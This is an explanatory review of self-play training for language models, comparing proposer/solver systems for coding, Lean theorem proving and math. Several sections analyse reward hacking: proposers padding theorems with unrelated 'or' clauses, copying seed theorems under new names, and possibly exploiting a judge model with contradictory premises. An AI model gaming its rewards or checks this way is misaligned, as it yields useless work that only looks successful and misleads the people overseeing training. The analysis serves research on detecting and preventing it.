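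The proposer in this system changes only the program, and the tests come with the original issues, so it can't rig the test script. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) closes part of the same gap by accepting a task only if the tests give stable results in repeated runs and at least one valid repair exists. Repeated runs would catch a test that fails at random, but not one that uses a hash of the code. *Socratic-SWE* also rewards a task for moving the solver in the same direction as a set of trusted problems would, rather than for being difficult.

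Both teams also ran their own versions of Self-play SWE-RL for comparison. Each row uses a different model and benchmark, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Before training | Self-play SWE-RL | The team's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 9B model, SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| Liang and colleagues, 30B model, SWE-Bench Pro | 27.7% | 29.1% | 31.7% |

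In two repeats, Self-play SWE-RL gained 4.4 and 1.4 points, compared with 10.4 and 7.8 on the same benchmarks in the original work. The repeats used different models, and at least one used much less computing power, so they don't contradict the original result. Liang and colleagues started from only 101 issues, and their first full round of training took fourteen update steps. Their scores also vary by more than a point between evaluation runs, so the 1.4-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the teacher's repairs to Self-play SWE-RL, without the new rules for choosing bugs, brought it to 29.9%, so the remaining 1.8 points are the best estimate of what those rules contribute.

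## Theorem proving: valid problems that stop being useful

Wrong code can pass a weak test, but a wrong proof can't get past the compiler for Lean, the proof language mentioned earlier, because it checks every step. A statement in Lean looks like this:

`theorem even_sum (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n ^ 2 + n`

The brackets introduce a whole number n, and any premises would go in further brackets. The part after the last colon is the conclusion, in this case that 2 divides n² + n. The proposer writes only this line, and the solver writes the proof.

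In Lean, the proposer supplies no answer key that could be wrong. The solver can't earn a reward for a wrong answer, because any proof that compiles is correct. If the statement is false, every attempt fails and the difficulty reward is zero.

The compiler doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. "If a real number x satisfies x² + 1 < 2x, then x = 17" has a valid proof because any conclusion follows from an impossible premise. No real number satisfies this one, since it would make (x − 1)² negative. "If x is positive, then x + 1,000 is positive" is also provable but about as useless.

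### STP: theorems the solver can barely prove

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes the Self-play Theorem Prover, one of the first self-play systems for language models that prove theorems. The system starts from LeanWorkbook, about 89,000 statements without proofs that software translated from ordinary mathematics. In each round, the proposer sees a statement that the solver has already proved, the proof, and one lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses, and writes a new, harder theorem. The solver makes 32 attempts at each new theorem and at each LeanWorkbook statement it hasn't proved yet.

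Both roles train by imitation rather than with a reward formula. The solver imitates its own correct proofs, except those of theorems it proves at least half the time. The proposer imitates the theorems that pass three filters.

1. The solve rate must be above zero and at most a quarter, which usually means between one and eight successes.
2. A correct proof must use the given lemma.
3. The theorem must not be among the 20% with the lowest "elegancy" score, which is the length of the shortest correct proof divided by the length of the statement.

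Dong and Ma added the third filter to discourage "artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals". A long statement with a short proof is probably padded, and the ratio of the two lengths can be computed without a judge. But the cut-off is relative, so if 90 of 100 theorems are padded, the filter removes 20 of them and the proposer still learns from 80 theorems, 70 of them padded. The filter also applies only to the theorems that the proposer imitates, so the solver can still train on the ones it removes.

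One example that Dong and Ma print to illustrate the format of the proposer's output has this problem. For positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1, the theorem claims that

a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4 and 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4.

The theorem is true, but it is much easier than it looks. In the first part, a/a² is 1/a, which is more than 1, so the sum is more than 3. In the second part, each denominator is 1, so the inequality reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4.

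Dong and Ma also saw the range of topics shrink. In early experiments, most new theorems after several rounds were about algebraic manipulation, even when the seed statements included number theory. They attribute this partly to the many inequalities in LeanWorkbook. They also point out that if the reward depends on each theorem separately, the proposer earns the most reward by repeatedly writing one kind of theorem.

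STP tries to keep topics from narrowing by weighting the proposer's training examples. For every unproved statement, it uses the model's own numerical summaries to find the most similar new theorem, and gives that theorem more weight. It also limits each lemma to a tenth of the proposer's inputs, because a few lemmas, such as the fact that squares are never negative, turned up far more often than others. The published ablations don't test either measure. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a later system for generating theorem statements, still lists the narrowing of topics among STP's weaknesses, along with unstable training.

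The unproved statements are a poor guide to what the solver should practise. Dong and Ma picked 20 of them at random after training and found that 13 had no proof. One was that f(f(x) + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every real x, with no condition on the function f, which is false if f is always 0. Another required an inequality involving 1/x² to hold at x = 0. By the end of training, the weighting was therefore pulling the proposer towards statements that mostly had no proof. This may do little harm, because the weighting mainly affects the choice of topic and the filters still require every theorem to have a proof.

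Dong and Ma report that the system proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier method, which trained only on proofs of the given statements. From their sample of 20, they estimate that between 39% and 69% of LeanWorkbook is provable. The self-generated theorems also helped on miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, where the final model's score fell from 61.2% to 58.3% when Dong and Ma retrained it without them. This comparison probably understates the theorems' value, since the retrained model still learned from LeanWorkbook proofs that self-play had helped to find.

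Self-generated theorems mainly help by giving the solver something to learn from. In runs with Isabelle, another proof assistant, the solver at one point wrote 2.5 million proofs for 79,000 unproved statements, and only 131 of those proofs were correct.

### Starting from the theorems that remain unsolved

STP builds new theorems from ones the solver has already proved. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019), an early proposal for self-play in Isabelle, explains why this may not be enough. Suppose someone trains a prover on a hundred known theorems plus Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The prover would master the hundred and then stall, because no small improvement would let it prove the conjecture. The proposal therefore calls for new conjectures that are useful for the target but not too hard for the current prover.

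Bailey and colleagues do something similar in Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS). They first built a set of hard target theorems by discarding statements that were easy for existing provers. They then had one of those provers attempt both each statement and its negation, and discarded any statement whose negation it proved, since that statement must be false. After the GPT-5 mini check described earlier, 3,323 targets remained. That check would have kept a target with contradictory premises, because its prompt told GPT-5 mini to treat such statements as solvable.

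In every round, the solver attempts each target eight times. For each target the solver has never proved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that should help, and the solver attempts that eight times too. The solver trains on correct proofs of theorems that it solves at most half the time.

The proposer's reward is R = D × G. D is the usual difficulty reward, 1 − s, set to zero for the easiest 30% of the batch. G comes from the Guide, a third copy of the starting model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The Guide reads the target and the new theorem and rates three things.

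| What the Guide rates | Scale |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the target | 0 (unrelated and trivial, or a copy) to 5 (very useful) |
| Complexity of the conclusion | 0 (one clear claim) to 4 (many unrelated claims joined by "or") |
| Redundant premises | 0 (none) or 1 (some) |

The ratings combine as

G = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

except that G is 0 whenever complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide rates it 4 for relevance, with a single clear conclusion and no redundant premises. Then D is 0.75, G is 7 and the reward is 5.25 out of a possible 7. If the proposer adds three unrelated "or" clauses and the solve rate stays the same, G drops to 0 and so does the reward.

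The starting model was bad at following instructions, and only 55% of its ratings were in a usable format. Bailey and colleagues raised this to above 99% by training it on 2,048 sample ratings by GPT-4.1 mini. They then froze it, so the Guide doesn't change during self-play.

They ran the system for about 200 rounds and went through the targets more than 230 times, which they describe as much longer than earlier work. It was longer in rounds but not in text. Their main run generated over 6 billion tokens, whereas STP's Lean run generated 51.3 billion in only 48 rounds. The number of rounds matters more here because the proposer's habits change a little with each update.

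### Results against the baselines

Bailey and colleagues compare methods by the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once. They also estimate the ceiling for each method by fitting a curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ),

where C is the number of outputs the model has generated so far, R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the point at which half of the gain has arrived, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

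The full system's fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. The system trailed STP at first but overtook it after about a million outputs.

Two of the other comparisons are less impressive than they sound. At 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family, but the larger model had only four attempts at each target and had not trained on them. The system also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, but it had 8 million outputs, against 4 million for the baseline. A second run of the baseline would probably have proved a few of those targets as well, because Bailey and colleagues selected targets that the first run had failed to prove.

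### What the proposer writes without the Guide

In the most informative ablation, Bailey and colleagues removed G from the reward, leaving only D. The proposer's prompt still included an unsolved target and asked for a simpler theorem that would help prove it.

Without the Guide, after about 4 million outputs, the share of the proposer's theorems whose conclusions joined several claims with "or" rose above 80%, compared with under 10% of the targets. Conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets throughout. Bailey and colleagues show what the two proposers wrote in round 195 for the same target, a theorem about the sides of a triangle. With the Guide, the proposer wrote a related theorem that assumes an order for the side lengths, an assumption needed to prove the target by cases. Without the Guide, it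 wrote a convoluted series of "or" clauses.

Without the Guide, far more of the theorems had solve rates in the range the solver learns from. The solver therefore trained on more theorems in each round, yet it proved fewer targets. A count of usable theorems would have ranked the worse system first. The admission check that Pu and colleagues found decisive for Python puzzles would not have helped either, because the solver had proved all of these theorems.

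### How an "or" sets the solve rate

Bailey and colleagues don't explain why the proposer settled on "or", but a small example shows how it could pay. The theorem from the start of this section, that 2 divides n² + n for every whole number n, is easy, because one of n and n + 1 is always even. All eight attempts would prove it, so it earns the proposer nothing. Now suppose the proposer writes:

"For every whole number n, 3 divides n² + 1, or 5 divides n² + 2, or 2 divides n² + n, or 7 divides n² + 1."

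An "or" statement can be proved by proving any one of its claims. Only the old claim about n² + n is ever true here, and it is always true. If each attempt picks a claim at random and tries to prove it, the solve rate averages one in four. The difficulty reward then averages 0.65, about as high as it can go with eight attempts. The proof needs the same mathematics as before. The solver is rewarded for finding the true claim, which it can do by trying n = 1. Once the solver has learned this, the proposer has to add more claims, or false ones that are harder to rule out, and the conclusions get longer.

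The trick that makes an easy theorem harder can also make a hopeless one solvable. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, or 2 divides n² + n" is provable through its second claim, although nobody has proved the first. A proposer that tends to write theorems that are too hard can make them provable by adding an easy alternative, which is useful if its reward depends only on the solve rate.

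Some "or" statements are good mathematics. "Every real number x satisfies x ≤ 1 or x² > x" needs both claims, because neither holds for every x. The Guide's rubric allows for this by penalising closely related alternatives less than unrelated ones. STP's length ratio is a cruder check for padding, but it would catch the four-claim example, which has a long statement and a short proof.

### Removing the target or freezing the proposer

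Bailey and colleagues also tested a proposer that never sees the targets and one that doesn't train. Neither of these versions used the Guide.

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Proposer trains | Guide | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | yes | yes | yes | fitted ceiling 67.1% |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | fitted ceiling 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | yes | no | no | fewer than without the Guide |
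| No targets | no | yes | no | no better than the baseline |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | – | – | – | baseline |

Without targets, the proposer was told to write a non-trivial theorem from a random area of mathematics, and its reward was D. It learned to write many theorems of suitable difficulty, but practising on them did not improve results on the targets. This is the clearest result in the table. In every version that beat the baseline, the proposer worked from an unsolved target.

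The frozen proposer can't drift, because it never learns. DeepMind's AlphaProof also uses a fixed model to write variations of a problem. But the frozen proposer's theorems came from a fixed range, and the solver soon learned to prove most of them. Each round had fewer theorems worth training on, until the system was doing little more than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The solver still proved fewer targets with the frozen proposer than with the one that filled its conclusions with "or" clauses. So training the proposer on solve rate alone was better than not training it at all, even though its theorems eventually got worse. The solver may have already gained from the earlier, better theorems, and some of the cluttered theorems may still have been useful.

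### A solver that repeats itself

Changes in the solver can also deprive the proposer of its reward. When Bailey and colleagues switched the solver's training method to CISPO, a grouped method like GRPO, the solver's entropy fell quickly. Its attempts became increasingly similar, so theorems tended to have a solve rate of either 0 or 1.

The proposer gets no reward for theorems that the solver always proves or never proves. If a solver proves each theorem with probability one half, the proposer's average difficulty reward is almost 0.5. If a solver instead always proves half of the theorems and never proves the rest, its average success rate is the same, but the proposer's reward is zero. When every theorem gets zero reward, the proposer has no signal about which ones are better, so it doesn't learn, and the solver gets no new theorems of the right difficulty.

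With CISPO, the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. With the other method, which strengthens correct proofs of theorems solved at most half the time, the solver's entropy stayed stable and the proposer learned. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the influence runs both ways, because a steady supply of new theorems also seems to keep the solver's attempts varied. They think a grouped method could also work with a bonus for variety or a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but they didn't test this.

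### How much did the Guide help?

The Guide clearly changed what the proposer wrote. The gap between under 10% and over 80% and the tenfold increase in length are both far too large to be noise. The Guide had a much smaller effect on the number of targets proved. The fitted ceilings of 67.1% and 65.5% differ by 1.6 points, or about 53 of the 3,323 targets.

To test their fits, Bailey and colleagues refit the main run's curve a hundred times, each time on a random half of its data. The ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than this. The gap between the two versions is about 1.6 points. If each ceiling has a standard error of 1.1 points, the standard error of the gap is also about 1.6 points. Leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered the ceiling by 1.6%. Refitting one run doesn't measure how much a second run with the same settings would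 differ, and that variation could be a larger source of error.

The version with the Guide had proved more targets at every point during training, which is stronger evidence for the Guide than the small difference between the two extrapolated ceilings. But it was already ahead when the proposer without the Guide began to write long "or" conclusions, at about 4 million outputs, so some of its advantage must have another cause. The Guide's relevance rating may have produced more useful theorems from the start, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

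Most of the gain from self-play didn't depend on the Guide. The version without it kept about three quarters of the gain if the 7% advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is in percentage points, and about two thirds if it is relative. The first reading puts the baseline's ceiling at about 60%. Seeing an unsolved target while writing the theorem seems to have mattered more than the Guide's score.

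The Guide should matter more in longer runs, because the proposer's theorems deteriorated only halfway through. This is probably the best argument for using the Guide, but the runs weren't long enough to test it.

### Could a proposer learn to please the Guide?

Bailey and colleagues call the method self-guided because the Guide starts as a copy of the solver, but the researchers set the Guide's standards. They did a long test run, read the proposer's theorems, identified flaws, changed the Guide's prompt to penalise those flaws, and repeated the process. The final rubric gives a score of zero to long lists of unrelated "or" claims. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can enforce a rule against a known flaw over 200 rounds, but much weaker evidence that it would notice a new flaw on its own. The two published measures, the share of "or" conclusions and their length, track what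 the rubric penalises, so they would not reveal a proposer that had found another way to write useless theorems.

One such way is to propose a theorem with impossible premises. The proposer could copy the target's conclusion and add premises that contradict each other in a way that takes some work to spot, like x² + 1 < 2x in a more elaborate form. The conclusion would be as simple as the target's and clearly related to it, and the premises would not be redundant, since the proof needs them. The solver would find the contradiction in some attempts and miss it in others, so the solve rate would be middling. The theorem could then earn a high reward, although it couldn't be used to prove the target because its premises never hold. The rubric doesn't mention contradictory premises. A careful Guide might still give the theorem a low relevance score, but it would have to notice the contradiction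 without seeing a proof.

The training curves don't show whether the proposer learned to exploit the Guide or kept writing good theorems. The Guide's scores started high and stayed high while the difficulty reward rose, and both cases would produce these curves. Exploitation is a concern because in Zhou's experiment with a judge that shared the solver's weaknesses, training raised the judge's approval but not the accuracy. The damage would be smaller in theorem proving because Lean still checks every proof. A mistaken Guide wastes the solver's practice but can't teach it false mathematics.

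Bailey and colleagues have some evidence that the theorems were useful. They looked at the last 300 targets that the solver proved and found that, as the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the theorems written for that target were suitable for training. One would expect this if the theorems were helping the solver reach the target, but it could also happen if the solver was simply getting better at that area of mathematics, so that both the target and the easier theorems about it became provable. A better test would be to train the solver on theorems written for other targets and measure whether it took longer to prove the original ones.

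They expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide as well, for example by giving high ratings to theorems that the solver proved shortly before it proved the target. This would base the Guide's judgement on results instead of appearances. But the Guide would become a third component that changes during training, and its training labels would have the same ambiguity as the evidence from the last 300 targets.

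Existing theory offers little help in predicting how such a system would behave. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), most theoretical work on self-play covers games between opponents, whereas a theorem proposer and solver have different but cooperative roles.

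## Rewarding problems for more than their difficulty

The Guide in Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover scores a new theorem by how useful it looks. Other researchers try to reward the proposer for how much a task improves the solver. They pick reference problems that represent the skills they want the solver to gain, then estimate whether practising the new task would help the solver with those problems. This reward should be small for ninety lines of addition or one more word-reversal puzzle, whatever the solve rate, because practising them rarely helps with anything else.

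### SOAR: train a copy and measure the gain

Ordinary reinforcement learning stalls on problems the solver never gets right. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected such problems by giving Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 128 tries at each question in three mathematics benchmarks and keeping the questions it failed every time. They used half for training and half for testing.

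SOAR's proposer is never given the hard problems. Its prompt contains a list of topics, such as algebra and geometry, and an instruction to write an original question with an answer. Each round has four steps.

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, in four groups of 64.
2. For each group, four copies of the solver train on the questions for ten short steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems.
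4. The system compares the copies' accuracy with the solver's accuracy before training. The average gain is the reward for every question in the group.

If the solver gets one of the 64 hard problems right before training and the copies average three correct afterwards, each question in the group earns 2/64, or about 0.03. The system then discards the copies, unless the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01. In that case it keeps one of the best group's copies as the new solver, and later questions have to help this better solver.

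The reward takes a lot of compute. Each round needs sixteen small training runs, so the full 200 rounds need 3,200. This took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs, or between 1,500 and 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model with only 3 billion parameters. The reward is also coarse, because a broken question in a good group gets the same reward as the best question in it.

Sundaram and colleagues tested the questions by training fresh solvers on the hard problems plus 128 extra questions from different sources. The table shows the share of hard test problems that each solver got right at least once in 32 tries. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

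| Source of the extra questions | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| No extra questions | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Proposer trained on the difficulty reward | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Proposer trained by SOAR | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| People (from MATH) | 21.8% | 11.9% |

SOAR's questions helped almost as much as questions written by people. Training on the hard MATH problems alone, with four times as many attempts per problem, reached only 12.4%, so extra computing power doesn't explain the gain. But the untrained model had failed each of the MATH test problems 128 times and still solved 7.5% of them in 32 new tries, so some of these problems were unlikely but possible for it to solve before training.

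SOAR's advantage over the difficulty reward is less certain. The MATH scores for the difficulty reward had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and one of the three proposers trained with that reward wrote questions that taught the solver little or nothing. Questions from an untrained proposer sometimes also worked as well as SOAR's. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the model could already write useful questions and that SOAR made it do so more reliably.

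### Useful questions with wrong answers

SOAR does not check the proposer's answers. When Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the questions that had led to a new solver, it judged 65% of them well-posed and only 33% of the answers correct. One question printed in the paper asks for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) without saying what f(x) equals, and the answer given is 2.

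When trained with the difficulty reward, the proposer gave correct answers to 55% of its questions, compared with 23% before training. One likely reason is that a wrong answer usually matches none of the solver's attempts, so the proposer earns nothing for it. Yet these questions helped the solver less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a stuck solver, the structure of a question matters more than a correct answer.

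That conclusion may be too strong, because the questions also differed in variety. By one measure, 128 questions from the proposer trained on difficulty contained only about 11 distinct ones, compared with 32 to 35 for SOAR's and 35 for the untrained proposer's. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of correct answers from that of variety. The wrong answers also had little chance to do harm, because on MATH the solver trained on the generated questions for only 64 steps before switching to real problems with correct answers. R-Zero's solver, by contrast, trains on majority-vote labels in every round.

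### CompassPlay: compare the directions of two updates

*CompassPlay*, from September 2026, avoids the extra training runs by estimating a task's effect from gradients. A model's loss on a solution measures how improbable that solution is under the model. The gradient of the loss gives, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient.

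Let g be the gradient for a new task, computed on a verified solution, and let g_ref be the average gradient for the reference problems. A step of size η against g lowers the loss on the reference problems by approximately

η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

The angle brackets mean the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. *CompassPlay* divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, and the proposer's reward is

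r = cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

This cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A task can earn the reward only if some but not all of the solver's attempts succeed.

For example, a model might have only two parameters and a reference gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5. The solver succeeds in three of eight attempts at each of three tasks, so the difficulty reward for each task is 0.625.

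| Task | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 4) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (10, 0) | 30 | 0.6 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

A small training step on task C changes the model but doesn't help with the reference problems. Task B has the largest inner product only because its gradient is ten units long, with a component of six along the reference direction and eight at right angles to it (6² + 8² = 10²). Task A's gradient points exactly along the reference direction, but only its cosine reflects this.

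The inner product more directly estimates what one step would achieve, and by that estimate task B helps most. However, a proposer can increase the inner product by writing tasks whose gradients are longer but no closer to the reference direction. The cosine removes this incentive. With one run of each, the cosine gave 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, and the inner product gave 56.0% and 45.2%. The inner product was ahead on mathematics until about step 160 of 200, so a shorter run would have favoured it there.

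### What training the proposer added

For coding, *CompassPlay* used the Absolute Zero setup with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference was a fixed set of 32 MATH problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver still trained only on Python puzzles. Scores are averages over three coding and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
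|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None, only the solver role trained | 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 3 | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Cosine with the reference gradient | 3 | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came without any reward for the proposer. Adding the difficulty reward raised the coding score by 1.9 points and lowered the mathematics score by 0.3 points. On a benchmark of 500 MATH problems, the run without a proposer reward scored 66.1%, compared with 60.7% for the difficulty reward and 63.3% for the cosine reward. That was a single run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Even without a reward, the proposer kept changing because it shared its weights with the solver.

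The cosine reward's 1.5-point lead on coding is several times larger than one would expect from variation between runs. Its 2.7-point lead on mathematics is only about one and a half standard errors, and that estimate is rough because there were three runs each. The reward also uses mathematics problems as its reference, so some lead on mathematics is expected, and the gain on coding is arguably more interesting.

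Computing the gradients increased the compute for a 200-step run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. After 40 GPU-hours each, the difficulty reward was ahead of the cosine reward on both coding and mathematics. After 69 GPU-hours each, the cosine reward was ahead by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

*CompassPlay* also compared its method with a version of SOAR, which scored below the untrained model on both subjects after 109 GPU-hours. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because the comparison used one run of 20 rounds instead of 200 and departed from the original recipe in five ways.

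### Copying the seed theorem

The theorem-proving version of *CompassPlay* exposed a new way for a proposer to cheat. It used the 3,323 target theorems from Bailey and colleagues but had no outside reference proofs. The proposer received a "seed", a target theorem the solver had already proved, and wrote a new theorem. The reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the seed.

The proposer could therefore see the theorem that defined its reward. Copying that theorem under a new name gives a task with nearly the same proof and gradient, so the cosine is close to 1. The other checks don't prevent this. Lean accepts the copy because the theorem is true. The solver has proved the seed before but may not prove it every time, so the copy can have a solve rate between 0 and 1 and qualify for the reward.

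With the cosine reward, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of their seeds by iteration 75. A theorem counted as a near-copy if more than 80% of the distinct tokens (words and symbols) in the two statements appeared in both. With the difficulty reward, under 1% were near-copies by iteration 40. In an audit at iteration 39, 77.5% of the theorems written for the cosine reward were identical to their seeds once names and spacing were standardised.

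SOAR avoids this by never showing its proposer the reference problems. In early experiments, Sundaram and colleagues found that a proposer given example questions often copied them.

The remedy in *CompassPlay* multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

r = cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J).

J is the number of distinct tokens that the new theorem and its seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has J = 1 and receives no reward. A theorem with a cosine of 0.9 and J = 0.75 receives 0.225, less than the 0.3 for a theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and J = 0.4.

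With this factor, the share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150. But J compares the tokens as written, so renaming also lowers it. If the proposer renames the theorem in the earlier statement `theorem even_sum (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n ^ 2 + n` and replaces `n` with `k`, the two statements share 9 of 13 distinct tokens. J is then 0.69, and the pure copy can still earn about 0.31. It would not be counted as a near-copy either, because it falls below the 80% threshold. The audit that standardises names would detect it, and that audit found only 1% pure renamings at iteration 40. *CompassPlay* reports no such audit for the later iterations.

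The effect on the solver was much smaller than the effect on copying. The table shows how many more targets the solver had proved with each version than with the difficulty reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115.

| Proposer's reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Extra targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

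Each version had only one run, and 13.6 theorems is 0.4% of the targets, well below the 1.1% that Bailey and colleagues set as their margin of caution. The ordering is plausible, but another run could change it. Even the version that mostly copied its seeds did no worse than the difficulty reward, perhaps because the solver also attempted every unsolved target in each iteration.

*CompassPlay* reports that the full reward reached 2,010 targets in 93 iterations, while the difficulty reward took 150 iterations to reach the same total. The full reward used 40% fewer GPU-hours to get there. By iteration 150 it had reached 2,031 targets. Both runs were adding few new targets by then, so a lead of only 21 targets corresponded to a large saving in time.

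### GASP: stepping stones towards a hard problem

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) let the proposer see the hard problem but designed the task so that it doesn't benefit from copying it. They selected 146 of 601 programming contest problems that a 7B model never solved in 100 tries, even after several runs of reinforcement learning. They call these problems goalposts.

The proposer first writes a lemma, which is an easier version of a goalpost. With p as the solve rate, the lemma earns [4p(1 − p)]⁵ if p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise. This reward peaks at p = 0.5. The proposer then writes a lift, which is a harder version of the lemma, without seeing the goalpost. The lift earns 10p((1 − p)/0.9)⁹ if p is between 0.1 and 0.5, and −0.5 otherwise. This reward peaks at p = 0.1.

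A copied goalpost would have a solve rate near zero, and the proposer would lose 0.5. In *CompassPlay*, copying benefited the proposer because the solver could already prove the seed. A copied lemma could still qualify as a lift, but a similarity filter rejects any task too close to an earlier accepted one.

Both rewards still depend only on the solve rate, so the proposer gets no extra reward for staying relevant to the goalpost. The goalpost steers the proposer through its prompt, much as the unsolved target does in Bailey and colleagues' system. On 216 newer contest problems, the method beat Absolute Zero's by 2.5% on the chance of solving a problem within 20 tries, and it did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the real problems. The solver also solved some goalposts that none of the baselines had. But Jana and colleagues chose the goalposts because earlier runs had failed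 on them, so another run of a baseline might have solved a few too.

### Rewarding the structure of optimisation problems

A proposer can also earn a reward for properties of the task itself. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on planning problems, such as deciding how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make. The proposer writes a description, a formal model with variables and limits, and code that finds the best plan. The solver sees only the description. An established optimisation program, such as Gurobi, computes the correct answer from the formal model.

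The proposer's reward is a product of three factors:

R = R_valid × R_correct × R_struct.

R_valid is 1 if the formal model has a best solution and 0 if it doesn't. R_correct is 1 if the proposer's code finds the same best value as the optimisation program, and a smaller constant if it doesn't. R_struct combines five scores for how many variables and limits matter and how strongly the limits connect the variables.

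Suppose the bakery earns 3 per loaf and 5 per cake and can sell at most 40 loaves and 30 cakes. The best plan is to make as many of each as it can sell, so the problem splits into two trivial questions. Now suppose a loaf also needs one unit of flour, a cake needs two, and only 80 units are available. The bakery then has to choose between loaves and cakes, and the best plan is 40 loaves and 20 cakes, for a profit of 220. R_struct is meant to favour problems like the second one, and it gives no credit for size that comes from repeating the same limit.

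The target for R_struct changes during training to match the structure of problems the solver currently finds moderately hard. Jiang and colleagues report better results with this reward than with one based on the solve rate. But none of the three factors, as the formula defines them, tests whether the description matches the formal model. If the description left out the flour limit, the formal model would still be valid, and a solver that correctly answered the question as written would be marked wrong.

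### How much comes from outside

All of these methods generate the solver's practice tasks, but most rely on problems from people to decide which tasks are worth practising.

| Method | Outside material | Does the proposer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Hundreds of hard problems with answers (359 for MATH) | No |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | 32 MATH problems with worked solutions | No |
| *CompassPlay*, theorems | 3,323 theorem statements without proofs | Yes, once the solver has proved them |
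| Jana and colleagues | 146 unsolved contest problems and their tests | Yes, when it writes a lemma |
| Jiang and colleagues | No training problems, but an optimisation program and five hand-designed scores | – |

The amount of outside data can be small, and it need not enter the solver's training directly. In SOAR, a solver trained only on generated questions still solved 18.1% of the hard MATH test problems, about as many as solvers that also trained on real ones. But SOAR had used the real problems to choose which generated questions to keep. Sundaram and colleagues call SOAR "data-free", meaning that it uses no data except the hard training problems, though those problems and their answers came from people.

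Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that some outside information is unavoidable in the long run. Their argument treats self-play as a way of producing training data, and says that it keeps working only if each round's data contains more for the model to learn than the last. They define what a model can learn from data X through compression, by looking for the model P that minimises

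|P| + E[log(1/P(X))].

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the average length of whatever the model fails to predict. The search covers only models within fixed limits on size and computation. For the best such model, P, the first term measures the learnable information and the second measures what still looks like noise. Neither a set of word-reversal puzzles nor a list of random numbers contains much to learn, because the best model of each is a short rule, which leaves almost nothing unpredicted in the puzzles and almost everything unpredicted in the random numbers.

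A task can therefore stop being noise when the learner gets bigger, so Liu and colleagues recommend increasing the model's size or thinking time as training goes on, and letting it look for new sources of information. They expect a closed loop to run out of learnable information because it only rearranges what is already in the model's weights. Their conference slides show that learnable information varied widely between rounds in three kinds of Python puzzle, instead of rising steadily.

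The limit holds in principle, but self-play may be far from reaching it. The rules of Go fit on a page, and programs that started from those rules alone became stronger than any human player. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept that computation can make hidden structure learnable. A Python interpreter may also add information missing from the weights, because it gives correct outputs that the model couldn't work out reliably. Liu and colleagues' measure also doesn't show whether the learnable structure is worth learning. A large set of chess puzzles may contain plenty of it and still not help a model repair software.
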